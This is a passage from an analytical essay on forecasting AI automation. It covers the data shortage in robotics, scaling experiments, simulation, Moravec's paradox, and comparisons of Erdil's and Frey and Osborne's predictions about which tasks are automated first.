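Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, asked how good a model could get from 200 million tokens with unlimited compute. In their best method, they penalised memorisation far more heavily than usual, trained many models separately and averaged the predictions. They estimate that the standard method would need 5.17 times as much data to do as well. The standard method already repeats its data, so some of this gain is in addition to the gain from repetition.

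Compute can therefore substitute for data, but only up to a modest factor with the methods tried so far. That may be enough to matter for language. By Kim and colleagues' figures, the web grows about 3 per cent a year, while pre-training compute grows about fourfold a year. Substitution helps much less when a robotics company has thousands of times too little data.

### The 100,000-year data gap

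The best-known measure of the robot data shortage comes from *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics* (Goldberg, 2025), a Science Robotics editorial by Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley. Using standard conversions from tokens to time, Goldberg estimated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the data used to train a large vision-language model, which learns from text and images together. The largest collection of remote-control robot recordings at the time held about one year of data, and a large group of people and robots had made it in under a year. At that rate, collecting a robot data set as big as ChatGPT's would take 100,000 years.

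Someone who reads 250 words a minute without stopping gets through about 20,000 tokens an hour, or about 17 trillion tokens in 100,000 years. That is a realistic training set for a large model in 2025. The world's stock of good text is larger, at about 300 trillion tokens according to an Epoch AI estimate quoted by Longterm Wiki.

Hours of reading and hours of folding towels aren't directly comparable, and nobody knows how many hours of data a general-purpose robot needs. A sixteen-year-old can load a dishwasher after fewer than 100,000 waking hours. Evolution gave the teenager a head start, but the comparison still shows that the amount of data needed depends on the learner as well as the task.

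Data collection has also sped up. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, the largest open collection of robot demonstrations, ABC-130K, contains 3,500 hours. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) and a survey, *Physical AI* (2026), describe far larger private collections. The table compares these collections with Goldberg's figures.

| Collection | Hours | Years of continuous recording |
|---|---|---|
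| ABC-130K, the largest open robot data set | 3,500 | 0.4 |
| Xiaomi, robot model of July 2026 | over 100,000 | 11 |
| Ambi Robotics, parcel-sorting machines | about 190,000 | 22 |
| Generalist AI, 2025 | over 270,000 | 31 |
| A study of self-driving | 500,000 | 57 |
| All of YouTube | about 300 million | 35,000 |
| Text and images for a vision-language model | about 880 million | 100,000 |

Measured against Generalist AI's 31 years of data, the gap is about 3,200-fold, not 100,000-fold. The gap will close in three and a half years if the largest collection grows tenfold a year, and in nearly twelve if it only doubles each year. Goldberg's figure described the collection rate of 2025, so it is a poor forecast.

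The table also suggests why driving got ahead of other physical work. People drive anyway, and a car can record how they move the wheel and pedals. They fold laundry with their hands, so there are no controls to record.

### What robot scaling experiments have found

If data are the constraint, robots should improve predictably as they get more data, and broadly they do. Sartor and Thompson (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws for Embodied AI*, analysed 198 papers to measure how compute, model size and data affect robot performance. *Teach and Grow* (2026), which reviews research of this kind, reports that performance improves with all three, roughly following a power law.

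*Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) tested how a robot's performance depends on the amount and variety of its training data. The researchers used hand-held grippers to record over 40,000 demonstrations, mostly of two tasks: pouring water into a mug and setting a computer mouse on its pad. They trained many policies (programs that turn what a robot sees into movements), varying the number of objects, places and demonstrations. Then they ran more than 15,000 trials on real robots, with objects or in places that were not in the training data.

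Scores rose roughly as a power law in the number of different places and objects. Extra demonstrations of the same object in the same place soon stopped helping. About 50 demonstrations in each of 32 places, with a different object in each, gave around 90 per cent success in new places. Four people then collected enough data for two new tasks, folding towels and unplugging a charger, in one afternoon.

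That is perhaps eight hours of human work per task. At the same rate, data for 10,000 simple tasks would take about 80,000 hours, less than Xiaomi has already collected. On this evidence, the data threshold for one short task at 90 per cent reliability is low. The hard part must be longer tasks, higher reliability, or a single model that can handle requests it was not trained for. The researchers left out the last problem because they expected it to need data from thousands of tasks.

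Studies of single models that do many tasks support the same conclusion, though less precisely. *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (2026) reports that success rates across 25 tasks on three kinds of robot kept rising as the training data grew from 3,000 to 20,000 hours. In *GigaBrain-0.7* (2026), extra robot data helped more with handling deformable objects than with an easier task. *Mind to Hand* (2025) found that a version of the language formula meant for scarce data closely predicted a robot model's errors.

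The Xiaomi experiments come closest to directly testing for a minimum data requirement. The team trained a five-billion-parameter model on an eighth, a quarter, a half and all of about 20,000 hours of recordings. With the two smaller amounts, errors on unseen data fell and then rose again as training went on, so additional compute made the model worse. With the two larger amounts, errors kept falling. Varying the model's size from two to ten billion parameters mattered less than varying the amount of data.

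Most of these results measure prediction error on recordings that the developers held back, and it is uncertain how closely this error tracks real performance. The 2024 study found that it often failed to match robots' performance in real trials, so the team ran many of them. *UniWAM* (2026), however, reports that prediction error fell and real success rose together as data grew from 250 to 5,000 hours. Prediction error may be more reliable for large models trained on varied data, but falling error alone is weak evidence that a robot can do a job.

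### Borrowing from language models

A vision-language model has already learned from the web what a dishwasher is and that plates go in it. Many advanced robot models therefore start with one and add a component trained on robot data to produce the movements. Rivière and Denain (2026) note in *Where Autonomy Works* that every leading company working on the hardest household and industrial tasks uses this kind of general pre-training. They cite a Toyota Research Institute comparison over 1,800 real and 47,000 simulated trials, in which a robot model with broad pre-training matched or beat specialist models on nearly all tasks. *Physical AI* lists a study in which pre-training on many robot tasks cut the data needed for a new task by a factor of three to five.

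Web data mostly teaches a model what to do. The Foundation for American Innovation's *How Frontier AI Models Could Leapfrog Robotics Progress* (2026) argues that small vision-language models are already good enough at this, so a new release from a leading laboratory seldom produces better robots. The longer version on the Substack ameliakmichael gives two examples. The company Physical Intelligence built its π0 model on an open model with three billion parameters, and Figure built its Helix on one with seven billion. A model that can already identify a wine glass reliably does not learn how hard to grip it by getting better at reading.

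Training on a mixture of plentiful and scarce data still depends on the scarce part. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) finds that, for language models, repetition becomes critical when any one part of the mixture runs short.

Some general models can now operate robots without having been trained to do so. According to Anthropic, a general chat model can, "on a good run", write its own software to steer a four-legged robot slowly around a maze, or move a plate from a counter to a stove. None of the models in that test could control a humanoid without a separately trained policy for movement. The models don't succeed reliably, but a few years earlier the same test would have been pointless.

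### Simulation

A good simulator turns a data problem into a compute problem, because a simulated robot can generate its own training data. Simulation works very well for walking. Understanding AI reports that Figure had a virtual copy of its humanoid try to walk millions of times, then put the resulting program into a real robot, which walked. Skild, another robotics company, trained a policy for the equivalent of 1,000 years in simulation, and the policy could control a four-legged robot even after engineers had sawn its legs in half.

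Handling objects is harder, partly because trial and error needs an occasional success to learn from, and a robot moving at random may never drive in a nail. In a 2017 experiment, researchers could not teach a simulated robot hand to hammer by rewarding only the finished job. When they also rewarded intermediate steps, the hand learned after 50 hours of training, but it hammered awkwardly. With 25 human demonstrations, it learned in about six hours.

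The other difficulty is the physics of gripping. Goldberg points out that gripping depends on tiny deformations and on friction between surfaces that nobody can measure well, and an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. A robot crossing a room can be ten centimetres off without trouble. This difference in the precision required fits the order in which physical skills arrived much better than a general claim that controlling a body is hard.

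Enough variety in simulated data may make up for some of its inaccuracy. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI generated 5,704 hours of simulated handling in 94,200 different virtual settings, and a real robot trained on this data could do several simple jobs, such as putting an apple on a plate. They did not attempt cloth, rope, food or tight insertions. Ranjay Krishna, who helped supervise the project, and Deepak Pathak, Skild's chief executive, expect variety to close the gap between simulation and reality. Most of the experts Understanding AI interviewed were less optimistic.

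### Collecting data from people

In remote operation, a person steers the robot through a job while it logs every joint position and camera image. This produces the recordings that best match the robot, but it is slow, because each hour of data occupies a robot and a skilled operator for at least an hour. Hand-held grippers, sensor gloves and exoskeletons let people record data without a robot. The 2024 imitation study could collect data in so many places only because its grippers were cheap and portable, and about 90 per cent of the recordings were usable.

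Video of people would be cheaper still. In May 2026 the start-up Shift offered to clean New York apartments for free so that it could film the work with cameras under the brims of the cleaners' caps and sell the footage to robotics companies. Goldberg was pessimistic about video in 2025 because recovering exact finger movements from a flat image is an unsolved problem, and he did not expect a solution in the foreseeable future.

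Later work has partly got around this problem. *HumanScale* (2026) trained models on 100 to 5,000 hours of first-person video before giving them robot data. Errors on robot tasks kept falling as the amount of video increased across this range, and according to the paper's title, such video can outperform real-robot data at this stage. *UniWAM* found that human video didn't help until there were about 1,000 hours of robot data, after which it helped more and more. With too little robot data, the model seems not to connect human hands with robot grippers. *GigaBrain-0.7* got its best results by combining data from robots, hand-held grippers and first-person video.

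So video of people can replace much of the robot data, but not all of it. Most of the useful video was recorded to train robots, and most of the 35,000 years of video on YouTube remains hard to use.

### Learning on the job

Robots that do paid work can collect data at no extra cost. Ambi Robotics gathered its 22 years of data in about four years, while its machines sorted more than 100 million parcels. Waymo's cars collect data the same way. But a robot has to be useful before anyone will deploy it, and it needs data to become useful, which Pathak calls a "chicken-and-egg problem".

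Goldberg's solution is to start with conventional engineering. Engineers program geometry and physics into a robot by hand to make it reliable enough for one job. That job produces data, which allow the robot to take on related jobs. Goldberg co-founded Ambi, and this is partly his own company's strategy. The Robot Report describes a heated debate among roboticists over whether to rely on more data or on this kind of engineering.

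The weakness of this approach is that the data lacks variety. If different places and objects are worth far more than repeated demonstrations, as the 2024 study found, 22 years of handling parcels will teach a robot rather little about kitchens. There are also few measurements of how much a robot improves from experience on the job. *Teach and Grow* notes that existing scaling laws mostly cover training before deployment, or extra computation during a single attempt, and do not describe a robot that keeps learning skills as it works.

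### Hands, speed and reliability

A shortage of data may not be the main obstacle. Rodney Brooks, the roboticist who co-founded the maker of the Roomba, argued in 2025 that humanoids would not learn dexterity from videos of people, because people depend on touch, which video does not record. Goldberg discussed these concerns in The Investor's Podcast's *TECH010* (2025), which contrasts the progress of robots that move around with the slow improvement of robot hands.

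But robots such as Neo can already do a good deal of housework when a person controls them remotely, so poor hands cannot fully explain why robots struggle to do it on their own. They may well explain the difficulty with buttons, shoelaces and other tasks that operators also find hard. Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* describes the same mismatch, with machines that give impressive demonstrations but behave unreliably in general settings, and attributes it to a lack of large and varied training data. Brooks's argument is also partly about data. If touch is essential, the shortage is worse than the table of hours suggests, because most of those hours include no touch data.

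Processing speed is another possible cause of the delay. A humanoid needs corrections to its joints hundreds or thousands of times a second, much faster than a large language model can respond. Developers therefore use small models on the robot, or let a slow model choose the action and a fast one carry it out. This is a limit on the compute for running a model, which is the quantity Moravec estimated, and more training compute would not remove it. It does not seem to slow progress much at present, since in Xiaomi's tests a larger model helped less than more data. That could change, because Generalist AI found that its small models stopped improving as data grew, as the scaling formula implies once the model-size term dominates. (*Physical AI* warns that this result comes from a company blog.) Robots' slow movement is a separate problem. Rivière and Denain estimate that robots are three to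 ten times slower than people, but do not consider this the main obstacle because a robot can work 20 hours a day.

Robots also have to be more reliable than chatbots, because their mistakes can break things, whereas a reader can discard a bad paragraph. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that warehouse systems succeed over 99 per cent of the time, and perhaps 99.9. If the failure rate were inversely proportional to the square root of the amount of data, going from 90 per cent success to 99.9 would take 10,000 times as much data. High standards therefore add to the data explanation by raising the amount of data that counts as enough. They also explain some of the reversal by themselves, since people began to rely on chatbots at error rates that no one would accept from a robot handling a knife.

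### The compute that nobody has spent

The most serious alternative explanation is that developers have never trained a robot model on anything like the scale of a language model. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that the largest robot models for handling objects used about 1 per cent of the training compute of leading models in other fields.

Even that overstates the compute devoted to robotics, because it includes the compute that went into any language or vision model inside the robot's program. Epoch AI could separate out the robot-specific compute for ten models, and the largest amount was about 10^23 FLOP, for Nvidia's GR00T-N1.5. That is about a third of Epoch's figure for GPT-3 and a five-thousandth of its figure for Grok 4, the largest language model in the comparison.

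So the late arrival of robots does not show that robotics needs more compute than language. If developers had stopped scaling language models at GPT-3, people might now think that machines can't do office work. A threshold that nobody has tried to reach could be anywhere above the largest amount of compute tried so far, including just above it.

Epoch AI observes that many of the best robot models come from laboratories that also build far larger language models. These laboratories have the compute to train larger robot models but choose not to, which suggests that they could not use the extra compute well.

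A rough calculation supports this. In Hoffmann and colleagues' results, the best ratio is about 20 tokens per parameter, so a data set of D tokens can make good use of about 0.3 × D^2 FLOP. Generalist AI's 270,000 hours are roughly 10^9 seconds. If each second of video and movement makes 1,000 tokens, the recordings contain 10^12 tokens, enough for about 3 × 10^23 FLOP. Making good use of as much compute as Grok 4 used would take about 11 million hours of recordings. The 1,000 tokens are an assumption and the ratio comes from text, so the answer could be out by a factor of ten or more either way. In the driving study, the best model size grew 1.5 times as fast as the data, which would let the same data use more compute. But it is hard to choose reasonable numbers that would make the robot recordings of 2025 enough for one of the largest training runs.

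Xiaomi's overfitting models are the best experimental evidence that robotics is short of data, but there is also some evidence against that view. Xiaomi used only 20,000 of its more than 100,000 hours of data in those experiments because its compute budget was limited, so not every robotics team has compute to spare. *RoboJEPA* (2026) found that a model's errors in predicting the results of a robot's actions fell along a smooth curve as training compute rose, with no sign that compute had stopped being useful. Epoch AI's case for data scarcity rests on correspondence with roboticists and on public comments, not on an experiment. Its comparison also leaves out Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics and other models whose compute it could not estimate.

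In 2025 and 2026, a shortage of varied data seems to limit robots' ability to handle objects more than a shortage of compute does, though compute is probably almost as limiting for teams that have built large datasets. We don't yet know how much compute a capable household robot would need if data were plentiful.

If that is right, the compute for much better robots may already exist. Epoch AI calls this a compute overhang and expects that robots could improve faster than usual once the data arrive. The data might arrive suddenly, because the *Leapfrog* essay suggests that a sufficiently able general model could avoid slow data collection by building accurate simulators or extracting movements from existing video. The essay also gives a reason for doubt: coding agents have not yet sped up robotics dramatically. Either way, a single-threshold model bases its date on the growth rate of compute,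 which is little help in predicting when an ability limited by something else will arrive.

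## Can the order in which tasks are automated be predicted?

If every task has its own threshold, forecasters need a way to estimate those thresholds before machines reach them. Nobody can yet calculate how much compute or data an unautomated task will need, so people have looked for rules for predicting the order in which tasks will be automated. Moravec ranked skills by their evolutionary age. Ege Erdil, a former researcher at Epoch AI, also considers how strongly evolution selected for a skill and how much training data exists for it. A third approach leaves biology out and checks each task against a list of features that favour machines.

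### Old skills and new ones

Moravec's paradox is the claim that formal reasoning is comparatively easy for machines, while perception and movement are hard. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec wrote that computers could match adults at intelligence tests and checkers, but that it was "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and mobility.

Moravec gave an evolutionary explanation, which the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan quotes at length in AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*. Moravec argued that the sensory and motor parts of the brain contain a billion years of experience of surviving in the world, whereas deliberate reasoning is "the thinnest veneer of human thought", perhaps less than 100,000 years old. In his view, people are so good at seeing and grasping that they don't notice the difficulty, and abstract thought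 seems hard only because they have not yet mastered it.

As a forecasting rule, this means that the older a skill is, the later machines will acquire it. The rule roughly fits the reversal, but it predicts the order of physical skills poorly. Animals have had eyes and moved about for some 500 million years, while the grasping hands of primates are only tens of millions of years old. If age decided the order, machines would have mastered grasping before vision or walking. Instead, they learned to recognise objects in the early 2010s, and robots trained in simulation now walk well but are still limited by how well they can use their hands.

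### What evolution could have optimised

Erdil (2024) points out in *Moravec's paradox and its implications* that basic communication is another exception, because it is an old skill but computers exchange information with each other far faster than people do. He keeps the evolutionary explanation but revises it, starting from the size of the genome.

The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between its neurons. Storing the strength of each one in one byte would take 100 terabytes. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs carrying two bits each, or about 750 megabytes. (Erdil gives 400 megabytes, which doesn't affect the argument.) The genome is therefore more than 100,000 times too small to list the brain's connections.

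So evolution could only shape the brain's general layout, some basic instincts and its learning method, rather than train it the way developers train a neural network. Each person has to learn the rest. Erdil estimates that the brain performs 10^14 to 10^16 FLOP per second, which comes to 10^23 to 10^25 FLOP over the roughly one billion seconds before age 30. Leading AI models are now trained with more compute than this, and far more data. If their learning algorithms were as good as the brain's, they would be superhuman. Since they still do worse than people at many tasks, the brain must have better algorithms for those tasks.

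In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, Erdil (2025) expects the brain's algorithmic advantage over AI to be largest in skills that are old and mattered greatly for survival and reproduction. Seeing, walking and grasping meet both conditions. Communication is old, but an animal gains little from being good at it while the rest of its species is bad at it. Scientific reasoning is too recent for evolution to have improved it much. AI can also make up for a worse algorithm with more data, so Erdil expects it to reach human level first at tasks where it has a larger data advantage and a smaller algorithmic disadvantage.

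The weakest step in this argument is Erdil's assumption that the brain runs several algorithms of differing quality, which is plausible but needs its own evidence. The size of the genome suggests that evolution improved the way the brain learns, but not that it gave movement a better learning method than reasoning. If the brain used one general method for everything, reasoning would benefit from that improvement as much as movement.

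Nobody can directly measure how much evolution has optimised a skill, so Erdil proposes estimating it from the gap between the median and the best performer among people with the same amount of training. Strong selection leaves little variation. Nobody has a metabolism ten times as efficient as other people's, but some mathematicians could easily be ten times as productive as others. A wide gap suggests that evolution has optimised the skill less, and so that it will be automated early. Erdil thinks people also use this gap to judge how hard a task is, which is why the paradox surprises them.

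The proxy is difficult to apply because people in different jobs rarely have equal training and Erdil relies on impressions of the gaps instead of measurements. It is also insufficient without the other half of his rule. He thinks the gap is wider among senior managers than among software engineers, so by the proxy alone, management should be automated first. But he expects AI to take over only parts of management, partly because there is so little data on it.

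### Features that favour machines

Davidson took a more practical approach in 2023, as part of his work on how quickly AI would go from automating some cognitive tasks to automating all of them. He listed features that should make a task easier for AI than its difficulty for people would suggest:

- Training data are plentiful, for example recordings of people doing the task.
- The task resembles what the model already does in training, such as predicting text.
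- The model can learn from short attempts and does not have to wait months for a result.
- Checking an answer is easier than finding one.
- It helps to memorise a lot of information or never to lose concentration.
- The model does not have to transfer skills from a simulation to the real world.
- Mistakes do limited damage.

A task is easier to automate when its answers are easy to check, because developers can let a model make millions of attempts and reward the correct ones, and users can rely on the answers without having to trust the model.

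The list has no weights, so it cannot rank a task that has some of the features and lacks others. Driving, for instance, has plenty of recorded data, but mistakes can kill. The features can also change if someone builds a better simulator or rearranges the work. Frey and Osborne, in *Generative AI and the Future of Work*, give the example of lamplighters. Engineers automated their job by installing electric lights and eventually controlling them from substations, not by building a robot that could carry a ladder and climb a lamppost. Any forecast based on how people do a task today will miss this kind of automation.

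### Has anyone tested the paradox?

Narayanan objects that nobody has tested how a task's difficulty for people relates to its difficulty for machines. A proper test would require measuring both for a fair sample of tasks and plotting them against each other, but AI researchers think only of the tasks that interest them.

Many tasks are easy for both people and machines, such as judging how bright an image is or playing tic-tac-toe. Programmers routinely solve thousands of these. Other tasks are hard for both, such as predicting hit songs or share prices, or reading undeciphered ancient scripts. Serious researchers mostly avoid them. They also avoid seeking exact solutions to the thousands of problems that computer scientists have proved to be NP-complete, which probably have no fast general solution, and work on easier approximations instead. That leaves tasks like playing soccer, which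 is easy for people and hard for machines, and tasks like searching the web, which is hard for people and easy for machines.

For example, suppose each of the four groups contains 100 tasks. Half of the tasks people find hard and half of the tasks they find easy are then hard for machines, so the correlation between human and machine difficulty is zero. If researchers ignore the two groups on which people and machines agree, the correlation among the remaining 200 tasks is −1. Moravec's paradox would then look like a general rule, even though human difficulty doesn't predict machine difficulty across the full set.

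Narayanan concludes that the paradox describes what the AI community finds worth working on and can't be used to predict what machines will do next. His main historical example is computer vision, which researchers used to cite alongside robotics as hard for machines. Around 2012, deep learning dramatically improved object recognition. The main scientific ideas dated from the 1980s, before Moravec published his book, but researchers had only just begun to run them on graphics chips. Narayanan thinks a similar breakthrough could happen in robotics, so telling manual workers that their jobs are safe is false comfort.

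This is a strong argument against the slogan that whatever is hard for people is easy for machines. It is weaker against Erdil's account, which predicts difficulty from selection and data, although his proxy reintroduces human difficulty. Forecasters of automation also need to sample only the tasks people are paid to do, rather than every conceivable task, so they can leave out tic-tac-toe.

Large samples of paid work do exist. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) are testing AI on more than 3,000 tasks based on the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations, and have collected over 17,000 evaluations from workers in those jobs. But they included only tasks that AI can do through text, which leaves out work such as plumbing and surgery. Narayanan's complaint therefore still holds for the comparison between physical and mental work, which matters most here.

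### An earlier ranking that failed

Long before ChatGPT, economists and forecasters tried to rank occupations by how likely they were to be automated. In *The Future of Employment*, Frey and Osborne (2013) estimated this probability for 702 occupations. Working with machine-learning researchers, they labelled 70 occupations by hand as fully automatable or not. They then trained a statistical classifier to extend those labels to the rest, using nine measures from a US government survey, including finger dexterity, originality and negotiation.

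When the researchers hid half of their labels, the classifier predicted them well, scoring about 0.9 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is random guessing. This showed that their opinions were consistent, but not that those opinions were correct.

The nine measures represented three bottlenecks: perception and manipulation, creative intelligence, and social intelligence. Frey and Osborne thought machines could already do almost anything else, given enough data. They expected a first wave of automation in transport, office support and factory production. Progress would then slow while engineers worked on perception and dexterity, and creative and social work would be automated last.

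The best-known estimate in "The Future of Employment" is that 47 per cent of US employment was at high risk of automation over "perhaps a decade or two", and that period has not yet ended. But the predicted order was wrong, because machines learned to write, draw and program before they could do most of the manual work that was supposed to be automated earlier.

Erdil uses the paper as an example of a forecast that relied too much on what computers could do at the time. He quotes a passage saying that computers depend on a programmer to write rules for every contingency. This is a little unfair, because Frey and Osborne go on to explain that large data sets were removing that limit, and they suggest that algorithms might learn to write programs from big databases of code. They had already identified the part of Erdil's rule that concerns data, but they made an exception for creativity because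 they thought nobody could state what makes an idea valuable clearly enough to put it in a program. Later models learned a good deal about this from examples and people's ratings.

In their reappraisal ten years later, Frey and Osborne acknowledged that they had rated scientists, software engineers and art directors as being at low risk of automation. They now thought AI could automate any task people can do remotely, but they still expected original ideas to remain a human strength and suggested that language models might already be close to their upper limit.

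Other experts have also struggled to predict automation. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers on when AI would reach various milestones. Their combined answers gave a 50 per cent chance that all human occupations would be fully automatable by 2116. A similar survey a year earlier had put that date at 2164. Even a rough rule could improve on forecasts that shift by 48 years between surveys.

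### Erdil's list after two years

In December 2024, Erdil listed the work he expected AI to automate early, in part or in full, and some jobs he expected it to automate later. The table compares his list with the closest occupations in the 2013 ranking.

| Work | Erdil, 2024 | Frey and Osborne, 2013 | Position by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and the reasoning parts of research | Early | 4.7% (mathematicians) | AI proves famous conjectures; results in other sciences are less clear |
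| Software engineering | Early | 4.2% (application developers) | Coding agents do whole tasks in routine use |
| Digital art, music and novels | Early | 4.2% (fine artists) | Images and songs are common; novels are hard to judge |
| Senior management done remotely | Early, in part | 1.5% (chief executives) | Little evidence either way |
| Surgery | Later | 0.4% (physicians and surgeons) | Still human work |
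| Plumbing | Later | 35% | Still human work |
| Car repair | Later | 59% | Still human work |

Mathematics and software are the two early items with clear results. Comparing each of them with surgery, plumbing and car repair gives six pairs, and Erdil put all six in the right order. Frey and Osborne got only the two involving surgery right.

Getting all six pairs right is less impressive than it sounds, because they amount to a single prediction that screen work would be automated before skilled manual work. Erdil made it two years after ChatGPT's release, when coding assistants and image generators were already in use. Frey and Osborne's later rule about remote work would also have given the right order for all six.

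Research mathematics was a bolder choice, because mathematicians still outperformed AI by a wide margin. Erdil predicted that the gap would close early because evolution had done little to make people good at the subject. The only obstacle he saw was a lack of good data, which he thought developers could overcome by paying experts and generating synthetic examples.

Epoch AI designed Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems, to be extremely hard. When the set was released in July 2025, the best model scored about 5 per cent. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent in September 2026 (rounded to 98 in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*). Later that month, it solved the last problem in the set that no AI had yet solved, as henry (2026) reported in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*.

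AI systems also began to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. In September, OpenAI's proof about the equations of fluid flow relied on a smooth outside force. Terence Tao's *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...* (November 2026) discusses a heavily AI-assisted proof by Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge that works without such a force. The same month brought an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (GeekRadar, December 2026) reported that an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture that month by constructing spaces that match an ordinary sphere continuously but not smoothly.

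Despite these successes, AI cannot solve every mathematical problem. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) that the company gave one model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. The model solved or made progress on 372, or about 9 per cent. Even so, Erdil's prediction about mathematics was clearly correct.

There is much less evidence on management. In a July 2026 survey of 1,106 employed Americans, Epoch AI found that one in five had seen AI take over all or most of a task that they or their team used to give to a colleague or contractor. The most common such task was analysing data, followed by reading documents and keeping records. AI is therefore doing some of the work that managers delegate, but this is little evidence of whether it can run a company.

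Erdil's prediction about which tasks would be automated late has held up, though robots are improving at some of the skills involved. Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) describes robots that used a key, made a peanut butter sandwich and turned a sock inside out. The average success rate was 52 per cent, and most tasks needed less than nine hours of new training data. Robots that can do these tasks are still a long way from repairing a gearbox, but the results don't suggest that dexterity is permanently out of reach.

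### Is reasoning harder than it looks?

Narayanan made something close to a prediction himself. *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026), the Berkman Klein Center's notice of his essay, quotes his view that "superhuman AI reasoning is a myth". He argued that reasoning programs had succeeded only in narrow domains with fixed rules, such as chess, and that AI that could replace human experts in open-ended domains, such as law and scientific research, was still "very much unsolved".

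Mathematics is a serious problem for the first claim. Within a year of Narayanan's essay, AI answered questions that the best human mathematicians could not. A mathematician may have to invent an object that nobody has thought of, whereas a chess player chooses from a short list of legal moves. Narayanan could reply that mathematics is still a closed domain because the rules of proof are fixed, but then "closed" can only mean that someone can check the result.

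That version of the argument has done much better. Narayanan suggested that AI's real limit might be a lack of verifiers, ways to get quick and accurate feedback on an answer. No system can write a million legal arguments and immediately learn which ones are good. But in mathematics, a model can write its proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Burnham's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* introduces 68 open problems already stated in Lean, so a computer can mark the answers without a human referee.

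Work without such checks has proved harder to automate. In October 2026 Epoch AI published the results of an attempt to automate its own research. Epoch AI's *AI adoption and use* reports that the best models could reliably do well-defined tasks but failed at the more open-ended parts, which prevented full automation. Claude Fable 5.2's 41.3 per cent success rate on freelance projects is further evidence of this difficulty. So Narayanan was wrong about the limits of machine reasoning in mathematics, but right that success in a domain with clear answers doesn't automatically carry over to one without them.

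### Where the rules disagree

Mathematics is both a recent skill and an easy one to check, so we can't use it to tell whether evolution or easy checking matters more. The same is true of software, which has both advantages, and plumbing, which has neither. To compare the two, we need tasks that have only one of these advantages.

Choosing a company's strategy is a recent skill, and people differ greatly in how well they do it. The evolutionary half of Erdil's account therefore suggests early automation. But there is little data, and it can take years to find out whether a decision was good, so Davidson's list suggests a delay. The delay looks like the better prediction so far, although the evidence is limited.

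Object recognition and walking are the opposite case. Both are ancient skills on which survival depended, so evolution should have given people a large advantage over machines. But machines learned both long before they could handle varied objects. Developers could train vision systems on huge collections of labelled photographs, and walking robots could practise in simulation, while data on handling objects are scarce. Erdil's full rule can accommodate this because it includes data, but then data, rather than evolution, explain most of the result.

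Physical Intelligence reaches a similar conclusion and describes Moravec's paradox as a problem of sparse data. When its researchers repeated their experiment with a standard vision-language model that had no general robot training, the model failed at every task. The company builds robot models from large data sets, so it has an interest in this explanation, but the comparison supports the explanation.

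If evolution matters beyond this, it should affect how efficiently people learn. A machine should need many times more experience than a person to learn dexterity, and the multiple should be smaller for language. For language, it is already about 5,000, based on Goldberg's estimate that a person would need 100,000 years to take in a large model's training data, compared with the lifetime of a twenty-year-old. Nobody has a comparable figure for household work, because no robot can yet do it as well as a person. If robots learn it with a smaller multiple, that would be strong evidence against the evolutionary explanation.

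Commercial effort makes the order harder to interpret. Companies have spent far more on language models than on robots, so language might have come first even if the two were equally difficult. Differences in effort may also partly explain why companies' models have different strengths, which human evolution can't explain. For example, Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that Astra scored a record 170 on Epoch AI's mathematics index but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 by 164 to 167 on software.

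However, companies also invest where early results are promising, so the effort a task gets depends partly on how easy it is. Driving has been slow to automate despite plenty of money and data. Waymo started testing on public roads more than 15 years ago, and its service still covers only some cities, most likely because driving mistakes can do serious harm.

Evolution adds fairly little that anyone has been able to test once data, checking, the consequences of mistakes and commercial effort are taken into account. It is still a reasonable guide to tasks that AI cannot do at all, because those have no trends to extrapolate. Together, the rules support only a rough order in which computer work with plentiful examples and quick, reliable checks comes early, and skilled manual work in unpredictable places comes late. They are little help with the large middle group, which includes management,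 law and most of science. They also don't specify how many FLOP or hours of data separate one task from the next, so anyone who builds a model with many thresholds still has to assume those distances.

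## Do AI abilities rise together or separately?

If AI got better at everything at once, it would matter much less which tasks are hard for machines. A training run that improved a model's chemistry would also improve its programming and legal advice, so a forecaster could follow one number instead of hundreds. The best evidence that AI abilities rise together comes from benchmarks, the standard tests for AI models. Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on the others, even when the subjects have little in common.

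### Extracting a general factor

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman found the same pattern in people. Those who did well on one kind of mental test tended to do well on other kinds, and he proposed that a single general ability explained this. In statistics, this idea takes the form of a general factor, a single dimension that accounts for most of the differences in scores across many tests.

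Suppose four models take three tests, with these invented scores:

| Model | Mathematics | Coding | Law | General score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 20 | 20 | −2.3 |
| B | 40 | 60 | 40 | −0.3 |
| C | 60 | 40 | 80 | 0.8 |
| D | 80 | 80 | 60 | 1.8 |

To calculate the last column, an analyst puts the tests on the same scale by subtracting each test's average from its scores and dividing by its standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. The analyst then finds the weights that make the weighted sum of the three adjusted scores vary most between models. The squares of the weights must add up to one, because otherwise larger weights would always increase the variation. The weights here are about 0.64 for mathematics and 0.54 each for coding and law.

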